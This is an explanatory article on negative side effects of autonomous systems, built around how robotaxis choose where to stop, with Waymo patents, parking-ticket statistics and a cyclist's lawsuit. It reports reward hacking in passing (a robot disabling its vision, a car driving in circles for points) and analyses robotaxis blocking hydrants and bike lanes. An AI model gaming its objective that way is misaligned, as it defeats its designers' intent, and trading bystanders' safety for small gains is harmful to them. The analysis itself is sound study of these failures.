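# Negative side effects of autonomous systems in parking and routing

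## What a negative side effect is

A negative side effect is harm that a system causes while pursuing its objective. The system's designers did not intend the harm, and the objective omits it or gives it too little weight. The term comes from research on artificial intelligence, where it applies mostly to machines that act without step-by-step human control, such as robots and driverless cars.

Suppose the operator of a robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers, has set it to let passengers out as near as possible to the door they asked for. The only open curb by the door is in front of a fire hydrant, so the car stops there and the passenger takes two steps to the door. During the minute the car was stopped, a fire crew would have had trouble getting at the water. The car followed its instruction without malfunctioning, but the instruction did not cover hydrants.

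### How an objective ranks actions

An objective function is the quantity that designers build a system to maximize or minimize, such as travel time or the quality of a stopping place (a stretch of curb or road where a robotaxi can pick up or drop off a passenger). In practice it is a formula that assigns a single number to each course of action. The planner, the part of the software that decides what the car does next, generates possible actions, predicts the results of each, computes its number and chooses the action with the best one.

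Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that engineers who plan motion call the formula a "cost" and minimize it, while researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a numerical reward, call it a "return" and maximize it. One is the negative of the other. The formula matters because of how it ranks drives. If G is a return, drive A ranks above drive B whenever G(A) is greater than G(B). A different formula will usually rank the same drives differently, and the car will behave differently even with the same sensors and map.

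In a hypothetical scoring formula, a parking space's score is minus the walking distance to the door in meters. The space at the hydrant, two meters from the door, scores −2, and a legal space 30 meters away scores −30, so the system chooses the hydrant. It would make the same choice if the legal space were three meters away, or if the building next door were on fire, because the formula includes only walking distance.

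Real driving involves many more considerations, and Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to think of each one, find a way to measure it and combine them all into one number. Designers usually do this with a weighted sum, which weights each consideration by its importance and lets the others outweigh it. The alternative is a hard constraint, which rules an option out whatever its other merits. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had started with a weighted sum, then adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. They would not have adjusted for a harm that nobody noticed during the trials.

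### Why a tiny gain can justify a large disturbance

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can penalize breaking it, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment therefore gives no weight to the rest, and a machine that optimizes it may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" on the task.

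Harm with a weight of zero adds nothing to the score, however large it is, so saving one second is enough to determine the system's choice.

Amodei and colleagues argue that even an indifferent machine's side effects are more likely to be harmful than helpful, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Streets are an example, and a car with no preference about hydrants will also block them more often than chance would predict. The law keeps human drivers away from hydrants, so on a crowded block the space beside one may be the only gap a car finds when it searches for open curb near its destination.

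On this account, the designer should have told the system to do the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Nobody has a formula for common sense, and the technical remedies researchers have proposed are meant to work without one.

### Gaps in what the machine knows

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, define negative side effects as undesired effects that a machine's actions have in addition to the intended ones when it operates in the open world. They trace these effects to gaps in the machine's model, its internal description of the world and of what its actions do there. For example, a car that minimizes travel time may drive fast through puddles and soak people on the sidewalk, because keeping up speed is its best choice and its model does not include the effect on pedestrians.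 They give several reasons for such gaps: designers cannot foresee every effect, conditions in use differ from those in testing, and people differ in what they object to.

Amodei and colleagues attribute side effects to a wrong objective. Saisubramanian and colleagues hold that side effects can also come from a good objective, and they cite driverless cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. Avoiding collisions is a good objective, but the cars lacked the information that a gull will move if a car edges toward it. The developers later added this information.

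Better knowledge solved the seagull problem, but it would not keep the car away from the hydrant. A car scored only on walking distance would still stop there, even with a perfect map of every hydrant in the city. Many harms require both a better model and a better objective to fix, though some require only one of them.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also classify side effects by seven properties. One is severity, which ranges from mild to safety-critical. A splashed coat is near the mild end, and their safety-critical example is a car that fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals. They suspect that many cases fall in between, serious enough to need attention but not serious enough to take the cars off the road. Another property is reversibility. The harm from blocking a driveway ends when the car pulls away, but an injury may be permanent. The same kind of stop can cause either.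 Futurism describes a lawsuit over a stop in a San Francisco bike lane by a car from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. The suit alleges that passengers getting out hit a cyclist with the car door and that the impact threw her into a second Waymo.

Avoidability depends on the options. If every road to the destination has puddles, changing the route won't keep pedestrians dry, and the designer has to decide how much delay keeping them dry is worth. Frequency matters because common effects leave a record. *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* (Popa, 2026) reports 64 such violations. Stochasticity describes whether the harm follows every time. A car standing in a busy bus lane always delays the next bus, whereas a car at a hydrant does damage only if something nearby catches fire.

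The last two properties affect whether anyone notices the side effect. Observability concerns what the machine can detect, which Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish from recognizing an effect as bad. A camera may detect the paint of a bike lane even though the software doesn't treat stopping there as harmful. They use "exclusivity" for whether the side effect prevents the machine from finishing its task. It did in the seagull example, but in the hydrant example the passenger still arrives and the log records a successful trip. Side effects that don't stop the task are typically harder to identify at the design stage.

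### Malfunctions, gaming and intent

Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude system failures and deliberate attacks from their subject. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says of accidents in general that a system can carry out its task effectively and still produce what its designers were trying to avoid. In a malfunction, by contrast, the task itself goes wrong. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a robotaxi that entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire truck crossing on red with its siren and lights on, although the rules of the road required the robotaxi to yield.

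Another case from the same paper is harder to classify. A vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but struck the pedestrian too. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath. Losing track of the pedestrian was a failure, but pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, and here it did terrible harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* advises tracing each failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or some interaction of these before blaming the objective. This advice also applies to less serious cases, such as a robotaxi photographed at a hydrant. The photograph is consistent with a formula that omits hydrants, a formula that gives them too little weight, and a map with the hydrant missing.

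Gaming, which Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking, also starts from a badly written objective. The machine finds an easy way to get a high score that defeats the purpose of the score. Their cleaning robot, rewarded for an environment free of messes, might disable its own vision so that it finds none. Knox and colleagues give a driving example in which a vehicle that earns points for progress drives in circles to keep collecting them and never arrives. That failure leaves the passenger dissatisfied, whereas in the hydrant case the passenger is content and the harm falls elsewhere. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), sufficiently capable systems often exploit loopholes in an objective, whether engineers wrote it by hand or derived it from examples.

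Harm that someone intends is not a side effect. If a person sends a driverless car to block a fire station, the harm is the objective. The case is less clear when an operator learns of a side effect and leaves the system running. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give the example of a developer whose recommendation system maximizes engagement on a social network. The developer discovers that it also sharply increases political polarization, and changes nothing. Korinek and Balwit call this a failure of social alignment, since the system serves its operator's goals at society's expense. Direct alignment, the match between the system and its operator, is intact. Lorente Martínez, in *When Accidents Become Design Choices*, judges the makers of routing apps more harshly, arguing that an accident designers choose not to fix has become part of the design. That seems right as a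 judgment about responsibility, but "side effect" remains a fair description because the mechanism inside the machine is the same before and after the discovery.

### Side effects and externalities

Long before there were robots, economists had a closely related idea called an externality, a cost that falls on people who take no part in the choice that causes it. (Benefits can also spill over, and these are called positive externalities.) In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou described a case in which A provides a paid service to B and incidentally does a disservice to others, who cannot obtain compensation. One of his examples was motor cars wearing out the surface of the roads. With a robotaxi, A is the company, B is the passenger and the others are the cyclist and the fire crew. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, explains that when the private cost of an activity is lower than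 its cost to society, there will be too much of it. If stopping at a hydrant costs neither the company nor the passenger anything, it will happen too often.

Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, and write that there is no need to prevent a side effect everyone likes. But the two ideas are not the same. Knox and colleagues observe that an objective that rewards progress and leaves out comfort may produce harsh acceleration, a side effect that falls on the customer rather than a third party. An externality also doesn't require an objective function, as when a human driver parks at a hydrant.

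The economic view also offers a standard for how much harm is acceptable, and that amount is rarely zero. Korinek and Balwit argue that a system should properly account for its externalities, which may mean accepting some of them for the sake of larger benefits. For example, a taxi can hardly stop without delaying someone.

### Four ways the harm gets in

Sometimes the objective has no term for the harm, as with the puddle and the walking-distance formula. Adding a term addresses that harm but not any others, and it can create new ones. Johnson, Henderson and colleagues (2017) studied software that picks routes by criteria such as beauty, and found that beautiful routes would take vehicles off highways and greatly increase traffic around parks.

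A term can also be present and lose. Knox and colleagues examined nine reward functions from published research on driverless cars and compared two outcomes: a car that stays parked, and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. These were research projects, one of them built around a racing game, and not the software of taxis in service, but the arithmetic behind the result is general. Say a completed trip earns 1 point, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs C points. If the car completes a fraction p of its trips and crashes on the rest, driving and parking come out equal when

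p × 1 − (1 − p) × C = 0, so that C = p / (1 − p).

A designer who would tolerate one crash in a thousand trips must therefore set C at 999. With a penalty of 10 and a reward of 1, driving scores higher than not driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in eleven. By this kind of test, even the strictest of the nine functions would have scored driving higher than not driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

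Other harms appear only when many vehicles do the same thing. In November 2026 a driver in San Francisco filmed 23 Waymos lined up behind a van that had apparently stopped in a traffic lane. According to Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, a double solid line kept them from going around it. One car waiting behind a van obeys the law and bothers almost nobody, but 23 obstruct the street, and cars that follow the same rule will all wait for the same reason. Routing apps have a similar weakness. Lorente Martínez describes how they treat the map as a network of roads, assign each road a weight and find the path with the lowest total for one driver. They plan around the rest of the traffic, but the score for each trip omits that trip's effect on everyone else. A single car on a side street makes little difference, but when the main road is jammed, the same calculation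 sends many drivers down the same side street.

Rules that fail in rare situations tend to work well the rest of the time. When a driverless car cannot work out how to proceed, it usually stops, and on most days this is safer than continuing to move. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) collects incidents in which stopping caused harm. In 2023 San Francisco's transportation agency reported that robotaxis had repeatedly made unplanned stops in travel lanes, blocking buses, light rail and streetcars. In 2025 a food-delivery vehicle got in the way of a fire truck. Amodei and colleagues discuss the wider problem as distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions unlike those it learned from. Ordinary testing is poorly suited to catching this problem, because one stop in front of an ambulance barely changes an average over a hundred thousand stops, and a shorter test may not include such a stop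 at all.

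## How a driverless taxi chooses a hydrant or a bike lane

*Quality Scoring for Pullovers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Pandit, Gutlansky and colleagues, 2022), a European patent application from Waymo, describes a way to rate every stopping place on a map before a car needs one. The US patent office granted the American version (Pandit, Gutlansky and colleagues, 2024) on October 29, 2024. The software in Waymo's cars may differ from this design, and the numbers in the application are only illustrations. But the design explicitly includes hydrants and bike lanes as weighted terms, which shows how a car could have a hydrant on its map and stop there anyway.

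### From the map to a score

Most of the computation for choosing a stopping place happens on a server, long before the trip. Software marks possible stopping places on the map, for instance one every meter, and updates them about once a week from observations of where vehicles stop. The server then gathers a set of inputs for each place and converts each input to a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most desirable.

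The first input measures how often the curb is free. A place scores near 1 if the curb there is usually empty and near 0 if something, such as parked cars or trash cans, usually occupies it. Places closer to a building entrance also score higher. Legal restrictions form a single input, which covers fire hydrants, yellow curbs and posted limits such as a ban on overnight parking. This puts a hydrant and an overnight ban on the same scale, even at noon, when the ban mostly doesn't matter but firefighters may still need the hydrant's water. Pandit and colleagues also include hydrants in the input for emergency vehicles, listing them with firehouses and hospitals as places where such vehicles are likely to be.

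The bike-lane input depends on how many cyclists use the lane. A quiet lane may barely change a place's overall score, while a busy one may make it very low. A separate input estimates inconvenience to other road users, including whether a driver stuck behind the robotaxi could get around it without crossing a yellow line. Double-parking, blocked driveways and parking tickets at earlier stops count against a place. Passengers' star ratings and the judgments of people who review recordings of past stops also matter.

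The server combines these inputs into one quality value for each place. A plain average would do, or a trained neural network, but the method that Pandit and colleagues work through is a weighted sum:

Q = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is an input and each w is its weight. In one example, free curb has a weight of 0.2, bicycle traffic 0.5 and general traffic 0.3. Between 4 and 6 on a weekday afternoon, one place has inputs of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so its quality value is 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.24. Between 2 and 3 in the morning, the same place gets 0.73 because bicycle and general traffic are lighter, even though free curb is even scarcer.

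If a place is too small or too narrow for the vehicle, the server may set its quality value to zero, regardless of the other inputs. The design does not treat legal restrictions this way, so a hydrant only lowers the total, and the other inputs can offset the reduction.

The weights can change with circumstances. The weight on bicycle traffic may rise in sunny weather, when more people cycle. Where stops are usually quick, the weight on inconvenience to others may fall to zero, so the score ignores it. This is partly reasonable, because blocking a lane for 30 seconds does less harm than blocking it for 10 minutes. But a fleet makes many quick stops, and a hundred 30-second stops block the lane for a total of 50 minutes.

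Engineers would choose the first weights by hand, then adjust them using logs and simulations to make more stops successful. Pandit and colleagues define a successful stop as a predictable one that ends where the passenger expected. Human reviewers would mark bad stops, such as those where the passenger has a long walk to the entrance, stays in the car longer than expected or is slow to get in. A stop at a hydrant two steps from the door has none of these problems. The history of a place does include tickets and blocked traffic, but it is one of fourteen inputs in the formula.

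### How much a short walk can outweigh

When a passenger asks for a particular spot, the software weighs the quality value against other considerations, such as travel time and how far the passenger would have to walk. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, quality has a weight of 0.2 and walking distance has a weight of 0.8. The walking input is 1 for any place within a set limit, such as 10 meters, and 0 for any place beyond it.

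With those weights, every place inside the limit scores at least 0.8 and every place outside it scores at most 0.2, so the worst bike lane within 10 meters would outrank a perfect space at 11. In any weighted sum of inputs between 0 and 1, a weight larger than all the others combined decides every comparison in which its input is 1 for one option and 0 for the other. Although the formula combines many considerations, in this example quality only affects the ranking of places on the same side of the walking limit.

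The result depends on the weights. For a passenger who has indicated a disability and needs more time, Pandit and colleagues raise the weight on quality to 0.9 and lower the weight on walking to 0.1. A place beyond the limit then scores higher than one within it if its quality value is more than about 0.11 better. In bad weather, they would instead give more weight to distance and less to inputs such as inconvenience to other vehicles.

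The 0.8 is probably a poor guide to the cars in service. Waymo warns riders on a help page that they may need to walk a bit, and lists red curbs and bus stops among the reasons a car might not reach their exact spot. The deployed software therefore seems to stop farther from riders in some cases to follow curb rules. Waymo also tells riders that a car will usually wait up to five minutes at a pickup, which is long for a stop that a formula may have treated as quick and given less weight.

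A car can also stop in a poor place because the alternatives are no better. If a passenger has put the map pin beside a bike lane and no place nearby scores higher, Pandit and colleagues see no use in suggesting another. If open curb seems unlikely, the car may take the first gap it finds, even a low-scoring one. According to road.cc, Christopher White, who directs the San Francisco Bike Coalition, says that Waymo's cars pull into bike lanes "all the time" for pickups and drop-offs, and that the companies call this normal practice. This is a critic's account of what the companies said, but the cars could behave as he describes without malfunctioning.

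### Three places on an invented block

An example shows what happens when a designer tries to correct such a formula by changing a weight. The block, inputs and weights are invented, and closeness to the door is added into the same sum as the other inputs. A robotaxi can stop in a gap at a hydrant right by the door, in a bike lane a few steps away or in a loading zone farther down the block. The bike lane gets a middling 0.5 for legality, as it might if stopping there were banned for only part of the day.

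| Place | Closeness (weight 0.5) | Free curb (0.2) | Legality (0.2) | Bike-lane clearance (0.1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Bike lane | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Loading zone | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.52 |

The car stops at the hydrant. The formula gives the hydrant the lowest possible score for legality, but its closeness and unoccupied curb more than offset that score.

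Suppose the fire department complains and the designer raises the weight on legality, leaving the other weights alone. Call the new weight w. The scores become:

- Hydrant: 0.80
- Bike lane: 0.65 + 0.5w
- Loading zone: 0.32 + w

The hydrant scores highest when the weight w is below 0.3, the bike lane when w is between 0.3 and 0.66, and the loading zone when w is above 0.66. If the designer doubles w from 0.2 to 0.4, the car stops in the bike lane instead of at the hydrant. Anyone who checked only for hydrant stops would conclude that the change had worked. The designer has to more than triple the original weight before the car uses the loading zone, which is the legal space.

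With the weight on legality back at 0.2, raising the weight on bike-lane clearance alone never moves the car to the loading zone, because the hydrant is just as clear of the bike lane and gains just as much. Raising both weights works better. With legality at 0.5, the loading zone scores highest once the weight on bike-lane clearance passes 0.18. But its lead over the hydrant is then only 0.02, and a slightly longer walk would reverse the result.

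No value of the weight w helps much if the map is wrong. Pandit and colleagues let an input settle at 0.5, meaning unknown, when there is little data for it. If the hydrant in the example were missing from the map and the legality of parking there stood at 0.5, the spot's score would rise with w, and the loading zone would score higher only if w were above 0.96.

### Why hydrants are harder to learn about than bike lanes

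A designer could try to learn the right weights from experience, by letting the fleet drive and penalizing bad outcomes. This is more likely to work for bike lanes than for hydrants, because the two harms occur so differently.

A taxi stopped at a hydrant rarely matters, but if there is a fire nearby, the delay may kill someone. Stopping in a busy bike lane almost always forces cyclists into traffic, where each one faces a small risk, though most get past safely.

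In an invented example, one hydrant stop in a million coincides with a fire and does 50,000 units of harm, while one bike-lane stop in 20 makes a cyclist swerve and does one unit. Both kinds of stop do an average of 0.05 units of harm. After 10,000 stops of each kind, the fleet's logs would contain about 500 swerves and, with 99 percent probability, no fires. The company would need about three million hydrant stops for a 95 percent chance of recording a fire. Software tuned on logs without a fire could learn to avoid bike lanes but would have no data showing that hydrant stops do harm.

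The software counts even a cyclist's swerve against a stop only if someone has specified that swerves are bad. The passenger, looking at a phone or gathering bags, may not notice the cyclist, so either kind of stop can get a five-star rating. The more serious harm in a bike lane, such as the injury alleged in the San Francisco cyclist's lawsuit, is also rare enough to be missing from a short record.

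Parking tickets can partly fill the gap, since an officer may write one even when there is no fire. But a ticket depends on an officer passing during the minute or so that the car is there. Tickets also measure enforcement rather than danger, so a hydrant on a street that nobody patrols would look like a good place to stop.

Another Waymo patent application, *Pull-Over Location Selection Using Machine Learning* (2023), would have the software learn from people's choices instead of from consequences. The car considers possible stopping places as little as half a meter apart. For each one, a trained model estimates the probability that it is the best place to stop, using features such as the distances to the nearest hydrant and to a crosswalk, and the width left for other vehicles to pass. The training examples come from human labelers, who draw a box around the good stretch of curb, or from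 logs of where human drivers pulled over.

If the people in the training data avoid hydrants, this method can teach the model to avoid them too, without any record of a blocked hydrant causing harm in a fire. The model can also learn bad habits. If human drivers drop people off in bike lanes, bike lanes will appear in the training data as good places to stop. Distance to a hydrant is also only one feature among many, so the model could still choose a spot near a hydrant that scores well on the others.

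Designers can handle hydrants more simply, by writing in the traffic code's rule against blocking them by hand. That rule reflects experience with more fires than any fleet will ever record. A flat rule suits bike lanes less well because the harm from blocking one varies with the hour and the number of cyclists, both of which the software can estimate. Where a bike lane runs along the whole curb, a ban on stopping in it would also keep the taxi from serving any door on that side of the block. These reasons favor a weighted penalty for bike lanes, provided the weight is high enough, but the penalty does not help a cyclist on a street where the law forbids the stop outright.

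### Ruling a place out

*Selecting vehicle locations* (Herbach and Fairfield, 2020), an earlier Waymo patent, describes a stricter method. It starts with a list of possible stopping places near the passenger, removes the "bad points", such as those in a no-parking zone or in front of a hydrant, and only then compares the cost of driving to each of the rest. This is a hard constraint, because a removed place can't be chosen however much time it would save. The two designs could be combined by running the filter before the scoring, but a scored input for hydrants would then have little effect.

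On the invented block, a filter that removes only the hydrant sends the car to the bike lane, which still outscores the loading zone 0.75 to 0.52. So a hard constraint, like a heavier weight, can move the harm elsewhere. The designer has to rule out the bike lane as well before the car will use the loading zone. A filter also cannot remove a hydrant that the map doesn't show.

Waymo does use fixed rules of this sort for some purposes. Slashdot's *Why Do Waymos Keep Loitering in Front of My House?* reports that the company made certain locations no-parking zones for its fleet after neighbors complained about cars lingering outside their homes. In an opinion piece for Streetsblog USA, *Waymo speaks we have more in common with urbanists than you might* (2026), the company's policy development and research manager writes that Waymo keeps to one waiting car per block face (one side of a street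 between two corners). Both rules deal with cars waiting between rides, which residents can watch day after day and report, while a one-minute stop at a hydrant is much less likely to produce a complaint.

Hard constraints become a problem when they leave the car no options. Herbach and Fairfield describe a case with five alternatives to the passenger's preferred spot. One is too close to another to count separately, two require crossing a street that the passenger would rather not cross, and one is in a no-parking zone. Applying all these filters leaves one alternative, which a delivery van could be occupying. The car would then have to look farther away, keep driving until a spot opens up, or break one of its rules.

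*ParkSense* (Hu and Li, 2026) proposes a system that chooses parking for food-delivery drivers by adding up three costs in dollars: the driver's walking time, the time it takes to park and the expected fine, which is the chance of a ticket multiplied by its price. The system also treats legality as a hard constraint, so it rules out illegal spots however low their total cost. Without that constraint, the expected fine would be a weak deterrent wherever enforcement is rare. At the paper's assumed walking speed and a wage of $20 an hour, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 ticket costs the driver 10 cents, about the same as walking 22 meters. According to the paper, UPS paid $23 million in parking fines in 2019, so even a large bill does not necessarily stop illegal parking.

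If no legal place exists, Hu and Li's system accepts places where the risk of a violation is below a threshold, such as 10 percent, and alerts the driver that only these are available. Whether it would accept a place next to a hydrant depends on the data used to estimate the risk. With data on parking rules, a clearly illegal place would have a risk of 100 percent and be rejected, but with ticket records from a street with few patrols, the estimate might be low enough for the system to accept it. The alert also assumes that a driver can look at the curb and reject the place, but a robotaxi has no driver.

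Ranking the stopping places is another way to avoid an empty list. *Evaluating pullovers for autonomous vehicles* (2024), a Waymo patent on grading the software's choices after the fact, sorts areas where a vehicle should not park for long into ranked groups. These areas include hydrants, fire lanes, red curbs and bus stops. Each stopping place takes the rank of the worst area it overlaps, and a place in a better group ranks above one in a worse group even if it is farther from the destination. If the loading zone on the invented block were in a better group than the other two places, it would come first at any walking distance within the search area. The grading framework discards only areas marked as unsafe, such as railroad tracks. A hydrant without that mark stays on the list, and a stop there could count as a success if everything else nearby ranked lower.

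When every stopping place within range is unsafe or taken, the framework records neither a success nor a failure and flags the destination for review. An engineer may then move the destination pin for later passengers, but the car already on the street still needs somewhere to stop.

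## Robotaxi parking tickets and a cyclist's injury

Parking tickets are a public record of where Waymo's cars actually stop. In San Francisco, the cars received 589 tickets in 2024, costing the company $65,065. According to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026), based on data from the city's transportation agency, they received 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by July 19, 2026. Fines since January 2025 came to $957,008. The weekly average rose from 11 tickets in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and about 145 in 2026.

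The most common violation, with 2,038 tickets, was parking in a stand, a space the city reserves for a particular kind of vehicle, such as a tour bus. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) lists the other leading violations as parking in prohibited zones, obstructing traffic, double parking and blocking bike lanes. No published account gives a number for bike lanes or lists hydrants as a category. Hydrant tickets may be counted under prohibited zones, or officers may have written very few, since a car at a hydrant is usually gone within minutes.

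The totals also mix different kinds of stop. The 2024 tickets included some for stopping in loading zones and street-cleaning zones, according to The Washington Times (2025). A street-cleaning ticket suggests a car waiting between rides, whereas a loading-zone ticket could easily come from a drop-off. Waymo said that most of its violations happened after a car dropped off a rider. According to city data, Waymo's cars also delayed the transit service by more than two hours in 2024, through illegal parking and collisions with transit vehicles. That is a small delay for a whole year, but the figure leaves out harm to cyclists and other drivers.

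### The same places and the same mistake

Three locations account for 15 percent of the tickets since January 2025. Officers wrote 577 tickets at 85 North Point Street, a block from the tourist piers at Fisherman's Wharf, 369 outside a parking garage two blocks away, and 288 on a short stretch of Drumm Street in the Financial District.

Cars running the same software would produce this pattern, because if the software ranks an illegal place first for one car, it will do the same for the next car with a similar request. Human drivers make different choices at the same address, and one who gets a ticket there may avoid it afterward. Waymo's patent application on scoring places describes a method that counts earlier tickets against a place. If the deployed software does this too, hundreds of tickets at one address should have pushed its score close to zero, so some other factor must have outweighed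 them. The published figures don't give dates for the tickets at each address, so Waymo may have fixed the problem partway through the period.

Another explanation, from Ottenheimer's (2026) hostile blog post *Waymo Fines Really Just Billionaires Buying City Streets for Waymo Elites*, is that a single parking officer walks the same block every morning. The 577 tickets span 565 days, or about one a day, which is what such an officer might write. A regular patrol could explain why this address has more tickets than others where the cars also stop illegally. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the officer would still have to find a car there almost every day.

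Waymo's cars received 83 citations in Austin between 2024 and July 2026, with fines totaling $9,325. 64 of the citations were for tow-away zones. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* also lists 13 for unpaid meters and nine for double parking. The three categories add up to 86, so some citations probably cover two violations. The largest fine, $519, was for stopping in a space for disabled drivers.

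Popa calls the tow-away tickets a sign of a "system-level bug", because every car running the software will misjudge the same zones. That is plausible, but it's impossible to tell from the number of tickets alone whether the map lacks the zones or the formula gives them too little weight.

Austin's fleet is much smaller, at roughly 200 cars according to InsideEVs, and it received fewer tickets in about two years than the San Francisco cars now receive in a week. If the software is much the same in both cities, most of the difference must come from the streets and the parking patrols. Ticket counts also leave out some problems. Carscoops describes a complaint that a Waymo blocked the entrance and exit of a church parking garage in Austin for more than five minutes during Sunday services.

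### Tickets per car and per trip

Waymo's fleet grew quickly over the same period, so a rise in tickets doesn't by itself mean the cars are parking worse. Dividing the number of tickets by the number of cars roughly corrects for this growth.

| Period | Tickets in San Francisco | Waymo cars | Tickets per car per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | About 300 in San Francisco | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | More than 800 in the Bay Area | 5.2 |
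| January 1 to July 19, 2026 | 4,131 | More than 1,200 in the Bay Area | 6.3 |

The 2024 fleet figure comes from heise online's *Waymo*, and the last two rates match Ottenheimer's calculation. By these figures, tickets grew faster than the fleet. The true increase in tickets per car is probably larger, because the later fleet figures include cars driving elsewhere in the Bay Area, where San Francisco's officers can't ticket them.

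Each car may also have become busier. Until June 2024, only people from a waiting list could ride in San Francisco, and a car that carries more passengers makes more stops. Tickets per trip would be a better measure, but the published ticket data doesn't include the number of Waymo trips in the city. *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for a legislative hearing, puts Waymo's passenger trips across the state at over a million a month as of September 2025. If half of a million monthly trips were in San Francisco, the cars received about one ticket for every 1,400 trips that year. The share of trips with an illegal stop must be higher, since officers don't see every stop.

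San Francisco issued 1.2 million parking tickets in 2024, worth almost $119 million, and about one in 2,000 went to Waymo. If the city's total stayed the same in 2025, Waymo's share rose to about one in 290. The city has nearly 500,000 registered vehicles, so the total works out to about 2.4 tickets per vehicle per year, although many of the tickets went to visitors. Waymo's cars got tickets at close to that rate in 2024 and at more than twice that rate afterward. But a taxi may stop dozens of times a day, while most private cars spend the day parked.

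A fairer comparison would be with taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers, but none of the published accounts gives their tickets per trip. Even that comparison would tend to make robotaxis look worse, because a human driver who sees an officer coming can pull away, and an officer can wave a driver on instead of writing a ticket. The record is good evidence that Waymo's cars stop illegally thousands of times a year, but it can't establish that they do so more often than human taxi drivers would.

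### Why the cars stop there

A Waymo spokesperson explained some of these stops in 2025, telling reporters that a car may use a commercial loading zone if the only other places are on a congested main road or much farther from where the rider needs to go. According to Carscoops, the company describes this as taking "the safest action available". Avoiding a congested road is a safety reason, but sparing the rider a long walk is mostly a matter of convenience. Both reasons fit a formula that treats legality as just one weighted term among others.

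Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, blames the city. San Francisco bars taxis from stopping at bus stops, hydrants, red curbs, driveways and bike lanes, and parked private cars take up much of the remaining curb. Herger argues that a robotaxi can hardly ever find a legal place to stop close to its passenger's destination, and that the city should give shared vehicles more space. The shortage is real and is a good defense of an occasional illegal stop, but it is a weaker defense of 577 tickets at one address, where the company could have moved the drop-off point to the nearest legal curb and asked passengers to walk.

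Waymo's stops in bike lanes have caused a sharper dispute. Christopher White of the San Francisco Bike Coalition, who objects to the stops, told Streetsblog NYC that companies justify the practice by saying "that's what customers expect". road.cc, a British cycling site that repeated the interview, reports an allegation that Waymo told campaigners it was "too high a bar" to expect the cars to respect bike lanes. Waymo denied saying so. Its spokesperson told road.cc that the cars put the safety of riders and other road users first and will often move down the street or circle the block to find an appropriate place to stop.

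White was describing what others had said, and the remarks quoted by road.cc refer to "the companies" without naming Waymo, so it is unclear from the public evidence what Waymo told the campaigners. But its cars do block bike lanes, which is among their most common violations in San Francisco. Hoodline's *Waymo Robotaxis Turn San Francisco Bike Lanes Into Drop-Off Zones* (2026) describes a June 2025 photograph by the UC Berkeley safety researcher Matthew Raifman that shows a Waymo car entering the bike lane near the Ferry Building. A fleet that often circles the block could still stop in bike lanes many times a week.

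Hoodline reports that Waymo responded to the complaints by calling pickup and drop-off "a complex challenge". The company also supports more passenger loading zones and better protection for bike lanes. City officials say the rule that robotaxis should use loading zones is already clear.

### The collision on 7th Street

Jenifer Hanki, a San Francisco cyclist, sued Waymo and its parent Alphabet on June 6, 2025. The following account is what her lawyers, Stephenson and Noosha (2025), allege in *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages*.

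Shortly after noon on February 16, 2025, Hanki was riding in the marked bike lane on 7th Street, between Stevenson Street and Market Street. A Waymo had pulled over at the curb beside the bike lane to let out four passengers. Signs at that curb banned stopping at all times, except for commercial vehicles with six wheels. A passenger in the back seat opened the left door into Hanki's path. At the same time, a second Waymo began crossing the bike lane from the other side to drop off passengers at the curb, which left Hanki no room to steer around the door. Her bicycle hit the door, which threw her against the side of the second car. She suffered brain, spine and soft-tissue injuries that, according to road.cc, prevented her from working or cycling.

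Several news reports describe the first car as stopped in the bike lane, but the complaint places it next to the lane. If the complaint is right, a penalty for blocking the bike lane would count little or nothing against the stop, although a penalty for stopping illegally would still apply at this curb. To foresee the danger, the software would have to predict that a passenger might open the left door as a cyclist was passing.

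Waymo's Safe Exit feature is supposed to detect nearby cyclists and pedestrians and warn passengers before they get out. The complaint alleges that it gave no warning. If so, the injury had several causes. The choice of curb may have been a side effect of how the software ranks stopping places, the missing warning could be a malfunction or a design flaw, and the second car made the door much harder to avoid.

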